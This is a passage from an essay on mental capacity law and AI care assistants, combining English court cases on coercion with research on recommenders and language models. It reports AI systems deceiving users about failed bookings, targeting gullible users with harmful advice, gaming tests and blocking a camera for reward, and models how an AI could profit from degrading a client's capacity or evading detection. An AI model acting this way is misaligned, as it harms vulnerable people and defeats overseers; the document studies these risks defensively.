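| Follow her latest answer | She has had the most time to think, and it is closest to the treatment | She may have spent little time in that device state |
| Follow her earliest answer | She will often have given it in her usual state | Its timing is arbitrary, and the law lets a capable person change her mind |
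| Show her the reasons she gave in the other state and ask again | It probably gives the fullest picture of her preferences | It takes a lot of time, and she can never judge from a neutral state |
| Redesign the treatments until she picks the same one in both states | It removes the disagreement | Such a treatment may not exist, and the search may narrow her choice too much |

Meier and D'Sa don't recommend one strategy for every case, because the choice depends on disputed views about authenticity. A stimulator can become part of a person's identity over time, so Meier and D'Sa refuse to assume that her authentic preference is the one she has when the stimulator is off. The same reasoning counts against treating a person's life without AI as her true life. The baseline-capacity rule doesn't need that claim, because it uses the comparison with life without AI only to decide whether the AI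 may override her.

The strategies become riskier when whoever asks the question prefers a particular answer. An AI assistant that is always on makes its own influence part of the client's usual state. If her latest answer counts, the AI can keep asking until she agrees and then stop. A safer rule would let the AI rely on her consent only if she agrees both with and without its influence. If she would agree 90 per cent of the time under its influence and 30 per cent of the time without it, the chance that she agrees in both states is at most 30 per cent, however persuasive the AI becomes. Any refusal would stand as long as she had capacity when she gave it.

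### How much a switch can undo

The proposed check works only if switching off the influence largely restores the person's earlier condition. Brain stimulation suits this check unusually well because the current is thought to inhibit nearby neurons much as a lesion would, but only while it flows, though some effects take up to a few hours to fade. The surgery also leaves scars, and prolonged stimulation may cause lasting changes. Even if everything else reverses, the patient usually remembers her first answer, so her second isn't independent of it.

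Other treatments are harder to reverse. Psychiatric drugs have half-lives of a few hours to several weeks, and Meier and D'Sa would consider the check only for short-acting ones, such as methylphenidate. The effects of electroconvulsive therapy last too long for repeated questioning to be practical, and psychosurgery permanently destroys tissue. Even a quick check can do harm, because switching off a stimulator that treats a psychiatric illness may cause extreme distress or make the patient dangerous to herself or others. A patient who has capacity may also refuse the check without losing her right to decide.

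An AI assistant's effects could cover a similar range. A woman whose altered reminders made her drowsy might recover within days, and an assessor could then ask her again. But in the earlier model of slow dependence, a woman who lost her assistant after six years took years to recover. An assessor who compared her with and without it during that time would find she lacked capacity either way.

Meier and D'Sa suggest that doctors should tell a patient if long stimulation might prevent her from returning to her earlier state, because she may lose the chance to compare the two states later. Before a client begins to depend on an AI assistant, the company that provides it could give her the same warning and arrange an independent assessment of her capacity while one is still possible.

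### The duty to help someone decide

English law already requires some of this, through the duty to take all practicable steps to help a person decide. Meier and D'Sa argue that these steps include changing the state of a stimulator, even if this is unlikely to restore her capacity.

Doctors have to leave the device on to help Margaret, but they had to switch it off to help the Dutch patient, so the duty doesn't favour either state. Doctors therefore compare the person's current state with the most capable state they can practicably bring about. The literal baseline-capacity rule leaves out any help the AI could give.

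The legal standard works well for the two women from the earlier examples. A carer can restore the 78-year-old's old reminder times, and someone can explain the move to the 82-year-old in short sentences over several days. Nobody may treat either woman as unable to decide until this help has been tried. Because the women actually receive the help, nobody has to estimate its effect. The result resembles that of the repaired rule whose baseline includes the help the AI owes.

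But the duty starts from the person's present condition, so it gives little protection against slow harm. In the model of slow dependence, the woman falls below the threshold in year 6. If her carers try every practicable step and she still can't decide in time, the Act allows someone else to decide for her. The baseline-capacity rule, with the inaction baseline, would still stop the AI from making that decision.

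### Mrs A and her husband

Relatives can also impair a person's capacity, and their influence is harder to remove. In *A Local Authority v A & Anor*, Bodey (2010) considered whether a married woman of 29 with a measured IQ of 53 could decide about contraception. The authorities had taken both her children into care at birth. She stopped having monthly contraceptive injections in the summer of 2008, around the time she married Mr A, who also had a learning disability. Her council asked the Court of Protection, which decides cases under the Mental Capacity Act, to declare that she lacked capacity and that contraception was in her interests.

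The council argued that Mrs A had to be able to picture what caring for a child would involve. Bodey rejected this test because he thought it would demand too much and would let professionals treat their own view of her interests as a finding about her capacity. She had to understand only the immediate medical questions, such as how each method works and what side effects it may have. She understood these, but the Act also required her to be able to use and weigh that information.

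There was strong evidence that her husband prevented her from doing so. She had been frightened when she thought she was pregnant, and had asked a staff member at her college whether her husband would notice if she had a coil fitted. She told her solicitor that her husband would throw her out if she didn't have a baby. He answered questions for her and refused to let social workers into the house. But when he was out of the courtroom, she told the judge how much she wanted a baby.

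Bodey relied on an earlier case about refusing treatment, which allowed other people to persuade a patient as strongly as they liked, provided they didn't overbear the independence of her decision. He found that Mr A had overborne his wife's independence, partly without realising it. Mrs A depended on her husband, feared rejection and wanted to please him, and nobody had helped him understand her difficulties. Bodey didn't blame him, but concluded that Mrs A lacked capacity because she could not weigh the arguments for and against contraception.

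The finding allowed the court to decide for her, but Bodey did not want to use force. The council had originally asked for permission to restrain and anaesthetise her if necessary. Her social worker agreed with him that this was "essentially a horrendous prospect". By the end of the hearing, the council wanted only a declaration that contraception was in her interests if she consented. Bodey refused to make it because it would be unnecessary if she consented and would achieve nothing if she didn't.

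Bodey preferred to help her reach a capable decision of her own. Professionals would explain contraception to her in simple terms, without her husband's pressure, and would also involve him in the discussions. Bodey could have ordered Mr A not to interfere, but he relied on Mr A's promise in court to let her see the professionals freely. He emphasised that no evidence showed pregnancy would endanger her physical or mental health, and said such a danger would have changed the balance.

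This strategy of restoring capacity before asking again gives Mrs A more say than an order would have. But she remained without contraception while the discussions went on, which was the outcome her husband wanted. A court or designer can therefore deny an influencer any authority over a person and still leave the influencer with the outcome he wanted. The repaired baseline rule has the same gap when an AI confuses a client who was about to cancel its service, because the service can continue while the client's capacity is being restored.

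### When pressure and impairment act together

Bodey wrote that Mrs A could not weigh the decision "because of the coercive pressure", but he also listed her learning disability and suggestibility among the causes. The later rulings on JB and ZX require a clear causal link to an impairment, so a judge hearing Mrs A's case today would have to explain more fully how her disability, and not just her husband, prevented her from deciding.

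39 Essex Chambers' *SW v (1) Nottingham City Council, and (2) JW* (2025) describes a case in which the difficulty arose again. A couple who had been married for over 29 years were living in the same care home when staff became concerned that the husband was controlling his wife. A judge found that his conduct was partly coercive and controlling, and the husband appealed. Mr Justice Poole dismissed the appeal but sent the case back to the judge, who still had to decide whether the wife's borderline intellectual functioning caused her inability to make decisions. Poole thought that being a victim of coercion was unlikely to count as an impairment in itself.

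A psychiatrist tried to separate the two causes in Poole (2026), in *Lancashire County Council v BC & Anor*. BC, a woman in her early thirties, had autism and complex post-traumatic stress disorder, and described a life of abuse and control by several people. The psychiatrist's report said it was unclear how far coercion affected her decisions apart from her diagnoses. In court, the psychiatrist said that BC would have been able to make the decisions in question but for the autism and the disorder. (Her partner denied abusing her, and Poole made no finding that he had.)

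The psychiatrist was answering the counterfactual question used in law, which is whether the person could decide if she had no impairment but other people still influenced her. Under the baseline-capacity rule, the question is instead whether she could decide with her impairment but without the influence.

The answers can differ, as the same invented scale shows. Suppose a person needs 60 points out of 100 to have capacity, and an impairment and another person's pressure each take away some points.

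| Points lost to impairment / pressure | Actual score | Score without impairment | Score without pressure | Able to decide but for the impairment? | Able to decide but for the pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 | 50 | 75 | 75 | Yes | Yes |
| 45 / 10 | 45 | 90 | 55 | Yes | No |
| 10 / 45 | 45 | 55 | 90 | No | Yes |
| 45 / 45 | 10 | 55 | 55 | No | No |

In the first row, neither cause alone would have left her unable to decide. She lacks capacity in law because of the impairment, but the baseline-capacity rule stops whoever applied the pressure from overriding her. In the second, the impairment is enough by itself, so both tests allow an override. In the third, a court applying a strict "but for" test would find no incapacity under the Act, since she couldn't have decided even without the impairment. The last row suggests that this test can be too strict. Either cause alone would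 have left her unable to decide, so removing only one would not restore her ability, but it would be odd to conclude that a severe impairment played no causal part.

Simple subtraction also ignores how causes can strengthen each other. BC's psychiatrist thought that the rigidity of her cultural background and the rigidity of her autism had amplified each other. It was also hard to predict when trauma would affect her. She sometimes dissociated during sex and could not use information in that state. Poole accepted that nobody could be precise about the risk, because "a controlled experiment cannot be carried out". The psychiatrist recommended reassessing her capacity after six months of therapy and support.

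If pressure alone has overcome someone's will, the High Court can use its *inherent jurisdiction*, a protective power outside the Act. Bodey explained that a judge can use this power to stop the coercion, so that the coerced person can get outside help and, if she has capacity, decide freely. If she lacks capacity, the aim is first to help her gain it.

English law requires an impairment for a finding of incapacity, which would affect how an AI system following the current-capacity rule could gain authority over someone. The AI could gain authority over a healthy woman by making her delirious, but probably not by bullying her until she gave in. But it could do so by bullying a woman whose mild dementia left her unable to resist. Long abuse could also cause a disorder that itself counts as an impairment. The legal test therefore gives less protection to people who are already vulnerable, who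 are also the most likely to need a care system.

### BU and the case against imagining the influence away

Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Coercive control, capacity and the resolution of an ethical dilemma* uses a 2021 case to argue against assessing people as though nobody had influenced them. BU, a 70-year-old woman with vascular dementia and considerable savings, had formed a relationship with NC, a man nearly 20 years younger. NC had many convictions, including for fraud and theft, and had served a sentence for dishonesty and blackmail. BU was ready to sell a large part of her investments to take part in his property plans, and her daughter went to court.

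Mrs Justice Roberts found that NC had deliberately undermined BU's independent decision-making for financial gain. She also found that BU lacked the capacity to decide whether to see him, because of both his control and the changes in BU's brain. An injunction had kept them apart for over a year, but BU still depended on him emotionally, which an expert called a "trauma bond". In the earlier case *Re LW*, another judge had warned that coercive control is particularly insidious when the victim's decision-making is impaired.

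In English law on wills, judges sometimes consider a person's potential to understand, apart from her present circumstances. Mental Capacity Law and Policy argues that this would be a serious mistake for someone like BU, because nobody could realistically remove NC's influence from her life. Although the approach is meant to discount NC's influence, it could benefit him. A judge who imagined BU without him might find that she had capacity and conclude that the court had no power under the Act to keep him away.

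This is a strong objection to using the baseline for everyone's decisions, but it does not defeat a rule that applies only to the party whose influence is in question. Under such a rule, NC could not take charge of BU's affairs on the ground that she lacked capacity, but the court could still protect her from him on that ground. Similarly, an AI that confused the 78-year-old could not override her, but a court or an independent carer could respond to her confusion. The designer should therefore state whose power the baseline limits.

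BU's case also shows why removing an influence may not reveal what a person's capacity would have been without it. Her dementia could have worsened during the year she spent apart from NC, and Roberts suspected that the court proceedings had helped her preserve her connection with him.

Roberts prohibited contact between BU and NC but told BU that this was not a "forever" order. She declared that therapy would be in BU's interests, so that BU might eventually make her own decision about NC, although the court had no evidence about who could provide the therapy. She also made 12-month orders to prevent a marriage or civil partnership between them. She expected her decision to distress BU. Mental Capacity Law and Policy supports combining a broad finding of incapacity with decisions that aim to restore the person's autonomy. It prefers this approach to the inherent jurisdiction, which lacks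 principles like those in the Act to guide the judge.

### Keeping power away from the influencer

When one person's influence has impaired another's capacity, courts give the decision to somebody other than the influencer. In BU's case, an independent deputy had authority over her finances and NC was banned from contact with her, so he had less power than before. Mr A also gained no authority over his wife when Bodey found that she lacked capacity. In the worked example, by contrast, the current-capacity rule lets the AI cause the woman's incapacity and then use the authority that her incapacity gives it.

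This protection works only if somebody notices the influence and acts on it, and most decisions never reach a judge. Mrs A's council had closed her case, but it investigated again after reports from her college and her mother. Mental Capacity Law and Policy calls it "terrifying" to imagine what would have happened to BU without her daughter's efforts.

Proving influence can also be slow. 39 Essex Chambers report that in the Nottingham case, the council's schedule of allegations ran to 20 pages, and the judge heard from the husband and 13 other witnesses over three days. One judge had earlier refused to hold a hearing about the facts because it would cause too much delay. On appeal, Poole regretted that the schedule made general statements about the effects of the husband's behaviour instead of setting out specific events.

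In the original example, if the AI makes the woman drowsy and nobody notices, it moves her into care and scores 9. If somebody notices, an independent decision-maker keeps her at home and the AI scores 3. If the probability of detection is *d*, the AI's average score is 9 − 6*d*, compared with 4 for leaving her alone. The AI therefore scores higher on average by degrading her capacity unless *d* is at least 5/6.

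Suppose the decision-maker also removes the AI after detecting its influence, much as Roberts kept NC away from BU. The AI then loses the 4 points it would have scored for her life at home, so detection leaves it with −1. Its average score becomes 9 − 10*d*, and a detection rate of one half is enough to remove the gain. But removing an AI that someone depends on could harm her, so another carer would have to take over at once.

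Someone who influences a person can also make that influence less likely to be detected. Mr A kept social workers out of the house, and Mrs A stopped attending the college where she had told staff about her difficulties. An AI assistant that controlled a woman's calls, appointments and care records could isolate her less noticeably. Her family and any assessor should be able to reach her and read the original records without going through the assistant.

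## Simulations: whether agents stop steering people

A programmer can rerun a simulated person's life without the AI, whereas nobody can rerun BU's last few years without NC. The programmer saves the person's starting state and the random numbers that stand for chance, then runs the program once with the AI and once without it. By running every client both ways and listing those who lacked capacity each time, the programmer could tell apart the three groups of clients described earlier, which no trial could do. The baseline is exact only in a simulation, because the programmer wrote the rules that produce it.

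Researchers have mostly simulated people's tastes, clicks and ratings, so any conclusion about capacity is an inference from that work.

### News recommenders scored on unchanged tastes

Farquhar and colleagues tried their path-specific objective on a simulated news service that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built for *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). The service has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Twenty copies run side by side for 2,000 steps, each with its own recommender, which earns a point for every click. Users who click come back more often, and all users become slightly more interested in the topics the recommender shows them.

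Population-based training replaces the worst recommenders with copies of the best every 10 steps. This can favour recommenders that have made their users easier to predict, even if no recommender planned to.

Farquhar and colleagues changed the score used for this selection. Suppose a user at first clicks on 30 per cent of politics articles and 40 per cent of sports articles, but weeks of being shown politics raise the first figure to 50 per cent. A recommender that shows politics then scores higher than one that shows sport if the score is based on her actual clicks, but lower (30 against 40) if it is based on her original tastes. Farquhar and colleagues tried three baselines, each with a rough counterpart for capacity.

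| Baseline | Tastes used in the score | Counterpart for capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Those the users started with | Her capacity on the first day |
| Default policy | Those they would have after random recommendations | Her capacity under a specified default service |
| Assumed trend | Those they would have if each user's favourite topic gained a little at every step | Her first-day capacity, less a standard allowance for ageing |

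Over 100 runs, all three reduced the drift in users' tastes by similar amounts, though the default policy reduced it slightly more than the others. Accuracy stayed about the same, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. Users' loyalty to the service changed as much as before, as intended, because Farquhar and colleagues thought it fair for a service to earn loyalty by being good.

Tastes still drifted under random recommendations, because users grow more interested in any topic they see. An accurate recommender shows the same topics repeatedly, so it changes people more than a random one does, whatever its incentives.

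The default policy also shows how hard it can be to define "without the AI". A news service has to show something, so Farquhar and colleagues used random articles to represent the AI's absence. Random medicine reminders would be a bad baseline for the 78-year-old, because they might confuse her as badly as the AI did, and the AI could then override her.

### Testing for the incentive and testing for harm

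A programmer can test separately whether an AI has an incentive to harm someone and whether it actually harms them. In the model of slow dependence, the woman loses 2 points of capacity a year through ageing and another 5 if an assistant takes over her decisions. To test for the incentive, the programmer switches off the 5-point loss and sees whether the assistant's best plan changes. To test for harm, they compare the woman with a copy of her who never had an assistant.

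The table shows both tests applied to three invented assistants, each planning ten years ahead. As before, a year at home scores 4 and a year in care scores 10. For the first two assistants, taking over her decisions lowers the score by 1 point a year. For the third, it saves effort and raises the score by half a point a year.

| Assistant | Score for taking over | Score for taking over, with the 5-point loss switched off | Score for leaving decisions to her | Her capacity in year 6 |
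|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current-capacity rule | 65 | 30 | 40 | 58 |
| Inaction baseline | 30 | 30 | 40 | 88 |
| Inaction baseline, taking over saves effort | 45 | 45 | 40 | 58 |

Only the first assistant changes its plan when the loss is switched off, so only it has an incentive to reduce her capacity. The third assistant harms her just as much without that incentive. The news recommenders trained on baseline tastes resemble the third assistant, since they no longer gained by changing their users but still changed them.

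### Moving the system on before it can profit

Krueger and colleagues had tried a different remedy. In one of their tests, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point at the next step. The researchers wanted agents that optimized only for the current step and so would never cooperate. Agents trained in the ordinary way almost never did, but under population-based training with large populations they often did, because selection favored agents that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation.

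Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves each agent to another copy of the environment after every step, so that the benefit of cooperating goes to whichever agent arrives next. This reduced cooperation almost to its ordinary level, although agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time when there were only 10 of them and selection happened at every step. A care company could do something similar by moving each assistant to a new client before the assistant could benefit from having confused the previous one.

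Context swapping did not work in the news simulation. Krueger and colleagues found that population-based training made users' interests drift faster and further, but only among recommenders that were right more than 60 per cent of the time. Swapping had no significant effect on this drift. Farquhar and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 runs instead of 20 and ten recommendations per step instead of one. With swapping, drift was slower at first but ended up greater than without it. Their explanation is that constantly moving a recommender slows its learning but eventually makes it more accurate, and accuracy causes drift. They also note that each agent returns to its old environment after a full rotation, so swapping weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it.

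Anyone who had stopped that simulation early would have concluded that context swapping protected users. Short tests of a care assistant could mislead in the same way, because dependence takes years to develop.

### Estimating the user who never met the recommender

Outside a simulation, somebody has to estimate the baseline from records. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated this task too, which let them compare the estimates with the truth. (Carroll also led the later work on Bob, Derek and Diana.)

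In a simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a user's taste is a direction on a circle, and she likes an item more the closer it lies to that direction. Users at certain points on the circle choose more predictably, so a recommender can gain by moving people there. The researchers trained a neural network on 7,500 user histories from a mixture of recommenders and held back another 2,500 for checking. The network was trained to infer how each user's tastes were changing using only what she was offered and what she chose. They then used it to predict how tastes would develop under random recommendations, and called the result *natural preference shifts*.

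They trained new recommenders on the equally weighted sum of three scores. The first is the user's engagement, judged by her actual tastes. The other two are calculated for the same items, one from her initial tastes and one from her natural tastes. The table gives the results when both training and scoring used the true simulated users.

| Recommender | Actual tastes | Initial tastes | Natural tastes | Sum |
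|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, ordinary | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, ordinary | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-term recommender got the most engagement by drawing users to one spot on the circle, until it was serving them items they would originally have slightly disliked. The penalty largely prevented this. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, nearly 30 per cent. The rise in the sum is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalised recommenders were trained to maximise that sum. Better evidence is that users' tastes stayed closer to where they would have gone without the recommender's influence.

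This penalty leaves some incentive to change people. A third of the score still depends on their actual tastes, so the recommender gains a little by making those tastes easier to satisfy, but the other two terms outweigh that gain. The path-specific objective, by contrast, removed the incentive but left some of the drift.

The estimates were least accurate for the recommenders that manipulated users most. When Carroll and colleagues trained the ordinary long-term recommender against their network instead of the true users, its true score on natural tastes was −1.83, but the network estimated +1.48. For the penalised recommender, the network estimated 4.41 and the true score was 4.43. On the sum of the three scores, the network correctly ranked the penalised long-term recommenders above the ordinary ones, whether they had trained on the true users or on the network. But it reversed the order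 of the two penalised ones, whose true sums were close. A regulator could therefore have used it to tell the two kinds apart, but not to make finer choices. A permission to override needs more precision, because a similar error could put a particular woman on the wrong side of the threshold.

Carroll and colleagues also considered users whose tastes earlier recommenders had already changed. Predicting from their current tastes would treat those changes as natural. They therefore proposed training one network to infer a user's first-day tastes from her later behaviour, and another to predict how those tastes would have developed under a different recommender. This is effectively the inaction baseline, though they don't call it that. The method has no true examples to learn from, because no user's history records what she would have become under another system. It can also go wrong if the other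 system differs greatly from those in the data.

### Language models that look for the persuadable

In the language-model experiments, the simulated people write messages and rate the replies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. The developers of this small model had already trained it to be safe, but within a few rounds it was telling some users that failed bookings had succeeded and encouraging others to take drugs.

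They then made most of the simulated therapy clients independent people who could make their own decisions. Only a few rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background notes implied that they were "gullible/overdependent on the chatbot therapist". Even when only 2 per cent were gullible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to treat everyone else properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original.

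This result probably matters most for a care system, because the model targeted the people whose capacity an assessor might doubt. However, the baseline-capacity rule would not help them, because the model exploited gullibility that it had not caused.

Another of their simulations does involve changing someone. For example, a user who is unsure whether to try smoking asks for advice. If he tries it, he enjoys it and rates the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more users would try it. A baseline objective could remove the gain in ratings by using those he would have given if the model had not influenced his decision. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic.

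They tried two other remedies instead. Mixing in safety data had little effect on the therapy model, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings, but the booking assistant, though it stopped lying about its failures, began talking users out of booking. A designer who listed forbidden ways to confuse someone would face the same problem, because the system could switch to a way that wasn't on the list.

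When the researchers had a model write out its reasoning privately, it almost always justified its harmful advice as being for the user's own good. They caution that such reasoning may not show why a model acts as it does. Still, a care system's stated concern for a client's welfare is poor evidence that its training didn't reward harming her.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, repeated three of these simulations with 11 models of different sizes and made half of the users in each persuadable. In the therapy setting, larger models exploited persuadable users less (the correlation between size and measured exploitation was −0.84). They exploited them more in the general-purpose chatbot setting (+0.81) and on political questions (+0.72). Models in the therapy setting received an explicit description of each client's character,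 whereas in the other two they had to infer it from how the user wrote, which larger models are presumably better at. A care system would more often have to infer it too, because real clients seldom come with such a description. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so these results do not establish how today's far larger models would behave.

### Newer ways of changing what a model gains

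Since 2025, researchers have tested several training objectives that change what a language model is rewarded for. These objectives are related to the baseline-capacity rule but don't test it, because none of them scores the model against the person as she would have been without its influence.

*MONA* comes closest to removing an incentive entirely. Its agents are trained only on the current step's reward and an overseer's forecast of how useful that step will be, so they gain nothing from what happens later. In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so easy that almost any program would pass. With the new method, it got a lower measured reward, but its programs did much better on independent tests. In another experiment, an agent in a simple grid world could block a camera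 and collect its reward twice for the same work. It learned to do this with ordinary training but not with the new method.

The method fails when the overseer's approval depends on how things turned out. An overseer who approved of a care plan after seeing how quietly the woman had settled in would restore the incentive to sedate her. The method also doesn't help with harmful behavior that is rewarded within a single step, as in Williams and colleagues' therapy and political conversations, which lasted only one reply.

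In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators rate advice after seeing a simulation of its consequences. In three simulated consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, training on these ratings left users better off than training on immediate ratings, and they remained satisfied. The method should help when clients like bad advice at the time and regret it later. It is less suitable for judging capacity, because the AI may have changed the person by the time they look back. For example, a woman kept drowsy and content in a care home might rate the decision to move there highly.

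*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) proposes an assistant that does the obvious parts of a task and leaves the person to decide where a real choice remains. It identifies those points by where its own predictions become uncertain. This goal gives the AI a reason to keep the person in charge, whereas a baseline rule only removes a reason to displace her. But if she stays in practice by doing the obvious parts, having the assistant do them could still erode her capacity.

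Changing a model's instructions is not a substitute for changing its training. *CogManip* (2026) reports that instructions to steer users or make them more dependent changed which manipulative tactics DeepSeek-V3.2 chose, but hardly affected GPT-5.4's choices. According to *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), models respond to incentives built into the structure of a task, such as a negotiation, but stating an incentive in the prompt isn't enough. So a developer who tells a care model that it would gain from a client's confusion, and sees no change, learns little about how training on that reward would affect the model.

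### From tastes to capacity

The basic mechanism should carry over from tastes to capacity, because the calculation is the same whatever the protected quantity represents, and the recommenders changed their behavior when their scores stopped rewarding changes to that quantity. The sizes of the effects don't carry over, and neither does the way these studies measure success.

Farquhar and colleagues report average drift, but whether a person has capacity depends on a threshold. Suppose 100 clients each score 90 out of 100 and need 60 to have capacity. If an assistant lowers every score by 10 points, all of them still have capacity. If another assistant lowers ten clients' scores by 40 points and leaves the rest unchanged, the average effect is only 4 points, but those ten clients lose capacity. A model that targets 2 per cent of its users could therefore do very well on average drift.

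The simulated people also behave as their designers chose. Carroll and colleagues built a world that rewarded manipulation. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a clear example, in which a prompt defines the user's satisfaction as +1 for agreement with what she already believes, even if it is false, 0 for a polite correction and −1 for an insult. A simulation of capacity would need similar rules for how fast people lose the ability to decide and whether they regain it, and mathematical models of skill differ on both. A designer could at least run the same assistant under several sets of rules and reject it if it harmed people under any plausible one. The choice of rules matters more as developers come to train on simulated people as well as test on them, an approach that *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes as increasingly promising.

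A simulated assistant can't tamper with the baseline, because the programmer computes it out of the assistant's reach. A real assistant would probably keep many of the records an estimator needs. If those records made a client look frailer on the first day than she was, her estimated baseline would fall and the permission to override would come sooner. A simulation could test this by letting the assistant write the records, giving the estimator only those records, and comparing the estimate with the baseline the programmer knows.

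## Trials and deployed systems: how far the baseline can be measured

Outside a simulation, researchers who want to know what someone would have been like without an AI have to use other people, or the person's own past, as a substitute. Randomised trials provide the best substitutes because chance decides who gets the AI, so the two groups are alike on average at the start. If people choose whether to use the AI, the groups may already differ. Records of people's conversations with an AI don't provide a substitute.

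### Trials that take the AI away

To learn how an AI affects people's own abilities, researchers have to test those people after removing the AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. For maths practice, some classes used a plain chat version of GPT-4, others used a version that gave hints but withheld the answers, and the rest had only their books and notes. Everyone then sat an exam without any help. Pupils with the plain version did 48 per cent better in practice than those with only books and notes, but 17 per cent worse in the exam. Pupils with the hint version did 127 per cent better in practice than those with only books and notes, and about the same in the exam.

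*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports an exam loss of 5.4 points out of 100, from an average of 32. The affected pupils did not think they had learned less, so asking a client how well she would manage without her AI assistant may be a poor way to find out. Because the exam took place in the same 90-minute session as the practice, it measured what pupils had learned that day, not whether they had lost an existing ability.

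Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 software developers two tasks that used an unfamiliar programming library. Half had an AI assistant, and all then took a quiz without it. According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent. Shen and Tamkin also report the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The four developers who let the AI write everything averaged 39 per cent. Two others, who had the AI write code and then asked it questions until they understood the result, averaged 86 per cent. But the developers chose how to use the AI, so the more curious ones might have learned more anyway.

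Some trials test people again later. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who solved introductory problems with AI remembered less about them straight afterwards (41 per cent against 53) and still remembered significantly less 48 hours later. By contrast, in Contractor and Reyes's *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, and those with AI did better on unaided tests, both immediately and, by a smaller margin, a week later. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) also reports no harm after the AI was removed, and a modest benefit for less educated participants.

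These results conflict less than they seem to. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, the gains lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor and faded for students who had it write for them. The harm in the other trials also seems to come mainly from skipped practice. So an assessor can't estimate a client's baseline by adding back a fixed number of points for each year of AI use. One client may ask her assistant to explain every bill while another has it pay the bills for her, and the same hours of use could affect the two women very differently.

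Most of these trials concern people learning something new, whereas the woman in the model of slow dependence loses an ability she already had. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) comes closer to her case because its 1,222 participants did arithmetic and reading comprehension rather than learning something new. Participants who had AI help and then lost it did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. Some of this effect may be due to frustration rather than lost ability. Frustration would still matter to an assessor who tested a woman just after she lost access to her AI assistant, because weighing a hard decision also takes persistence.

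Some longer trials have no group without AI. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, followed undergraduates for seven weeks, but all of them had begun with the same AI-assisted exercise, and the trial compared only ways of practising afterwards. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned whether participants typed or spoke and what kind of subject they discussed. The "control" groups also used ChatGPT, either by typing or on subjects of their own choice.

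Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely but spent less time with other people. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes, since nobody in the trial went without a chatbot. The heaviest users ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, but participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may have used it more.

None of these trials tested decision-making capacity. Fang and colleagues measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use, and the others mostly measured learning or performance at a task. Someone who does much worse in a maths exam can still understand a move into care, and legally needs to retain the relevant information only for a short time. The trials make it plausible that handing over decisions weakens a person's ability to make them, but they don't show how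 much delegation would bring anyone below the legal threshold.

### What an average leaves open

Even a perfect trial of capacity would measure only an average effect. In the Turkish school, the scores of pupils without AI typically differed from their average by about 28 points, five times the average loss from using the plain chatbot. A pupil who scored 20 after using the chatbot might have scored 10 or 60 without it.

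Suppose 100 elderly people have an AI assistant for five years and 100 similar people don't. At the end, 70 people in the first group and 80 in the second have capacity. If we ignore sampling error, the assistant has reduced the number of capable people by ten. If the assistant is then to override one of the 30 people in its group who lack capacity, the baseline-capacity rule requires somebody to work out whether she would have had capacity without the assistant.

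If the assistant never helped anyone gain or keep capacity, it took capacity away from exactly ten people, and she has a one in three chance of being among them. But it may have given capacity to as many as all 20 people who would otherwise have lacked it. In that case it took capacity away from 30 others, including her. The trial result is therefore compatible with any probability from one third to certainty that she would have been capable without the assistant.

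A larger trial would make the figures of 70 and 80 more precise, but it wouldn't narrow this range, because each person would still be observed either with the assistant or without it, never both. An average is enough for a regulator deciding whether a company may sell the assistant, but not for deciding whether the assistant may override this woman.

### Schools and hospitals after AI arrived

Researchers can follow people for longer if they don't control who uses AI. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) studied 26,811 Chinese pupils in grades 7 to 12 over 30 months. According to the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, the pupils lived in one county and began using AI on their own, at different times. Strömberg and colleagues compared the change in each pupil's results after that pupil started using AI with the change in other pupils' results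 over the same months.

Homework scores rose by 18 per cent, and The Decoder reports that the average time per assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes. Scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20 per cent within six months. Scores in the two important entrance exams fell by 18 and 24 per cent, but the full loss took about two years to appear. If decision-making capacity declined as slowly, a trial lasting a few months would make an assistant look much safer than it was.

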